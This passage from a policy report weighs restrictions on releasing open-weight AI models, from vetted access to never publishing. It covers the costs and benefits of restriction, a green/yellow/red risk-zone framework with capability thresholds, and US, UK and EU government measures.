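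**Vetted download** lets approved people hold the weights, so it keeps most of the research benefits. But any recipient could leak them. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Meta's original LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Vetting therefore works best with a small group. It should stop an impulsive person or a fraud gang more reliably than a state that can recruit or hack a recipient.

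**Never publishing the weights** is the strongest option, and it affects even well-resourced actors unless they can steal the model or build their own. But other developers may not do the same, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose a shared system in which developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe.

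### What restrictions cost

Every restriction on weights also limits people who mean no harm. A hospital may want to run a model on its own computers so that patient records stay there, and a school may need one that works without a reliable internet connection. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a downloaded model themselves. Defenders can use a downloaded model to search their own software for flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge for GLM-5.3.

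Open weights also make safety research possible. FAR.AI needed published weights to measure the safety gap, as did other researchers who compared base and tuned models for bias. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Outside testers can imitate a real attacker more closely if they can modify a model than if they can only send it prompts.

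The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but say that studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy are limited. Businesses clearly want these models, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which is critical of Chinese open-weight models, found that American companies already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models.

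*The International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk of a release. This is plausible for most models, because they are far from the frontier and add little to what criminals already have. These benefits are also a reason to prefer precautions that place little burden on legitimate users. Filtering specialised biology out of the training data mainly inconveniences some biologists, whereas withholding the weights affects everyone who wanted them.

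### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant to match the restriction to the danger. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after the developer takes precautions.

| Zone | Judgement of the risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards or train the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
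| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or host the model while considering whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The requirement for the green zone covers modified versions of a model as well as the version the developer ships. A model that would be dangerous without its refusals therefore can't be in the green zone, even if its refusal rate is high.

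Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should leave the green zone at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because its developer has no monitoring or account checks to reduce some of the risk and cannot keep the most capable actors from using the model.

Suppose a company treats a closed model as dangerous once it scores 60 on a hacking test. If a capable adversary could raise an open-weight model's score by 15 points, a model that scores 45 at release could reach 60. The company should set its threshold for open releases at 45 or below.

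A developer shouldn't count the same danger twice. If it measured a score of 60 after adversarial training, it shouldn't subtract another 15 points for that training. It might still want a lower threshold to allow for attacks it didn't anticipate and for the loss of monitoring. The framework doesn't specify how much lower. It recommends an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can cope. That allows for differences between countries and kinds of risk, but it also makes it easy for a developer eager to publish the model to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

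Most of the yellow zone's precautions depend on the developer controlling access, so they end when the developer publishes the weights. A staged release therefore makes sense only if the risk falls far enough before then, for example because defenders have fixed the relevant flaws or the developer has retrained the model on safer data. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access before full release, but they don't say which zone it belonged in when Z.ai published the weights. Later tests by Anthropic and others make it hard to believe that it belonged in the green zone.

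Thresholds could also rise over time. If people use open models to build better defences, a capability level that is dangerous today may be tolerable in two years. Tse and colleagues agree this is possible but say it depends on whether defences improve faster than the models and the attackers who use them. They also advise developers to review their thresholds periodically to account for the cumulative risk of successive releases.

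### What governments ask of developers

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models without restricting them. It judged that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

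President Trump rescinded the executive order behind that advice in January 2025. The nearest thing to a successor is a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which the White House showed to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan, it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, though open-weight models might have to be tested later if they make a leap in capability.

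The details are hard to check because the White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

Exempting open models from testing before release is reasonable as long as American open models stay well behind the most capable closed ones. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter evaluation for models far below that level. A permanent exemption would skip the models that most need testing before release, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

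Governments continue to monitor open-weight models much as the NTIA advised. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. A gap like this between launch and weight release gives a government some chance to warn defenders. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared almost three weeks after the weights did, which was too late to influence the release, though it could still help defenders decide what to fix first.

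More recent American proposals focus on Chinese models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations included building an American alternative and finding out which models are running in the country. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. This would include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Disclosure might reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and help companies respond when someone finds a flaw in a model, but it would have no effect on ransomware gangs, because they don't disclose the software they use.

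Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since customs officers can stop a shipment of processors but not a file already on thousands of computers. If the White House is right that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, though, companies can evade even this control.

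The European Union relies more on duties before release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if they publish the weights under an open licence. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the models. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

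Such duties can influence whether a developer filters its data and tests for the worst case. Their effect on misuse depends on how regulators define adequate testing, since a developer could test only the tuned model's refusals and learn little about the base weights. The EU's rules also treat a company that substantially modifies a model as the provider of a new one, with its own duties. That gives a business a reason to repeat the safety tests after retraining, but someone who anonymously uploads a version with the refusals removed is unlikely to comply.
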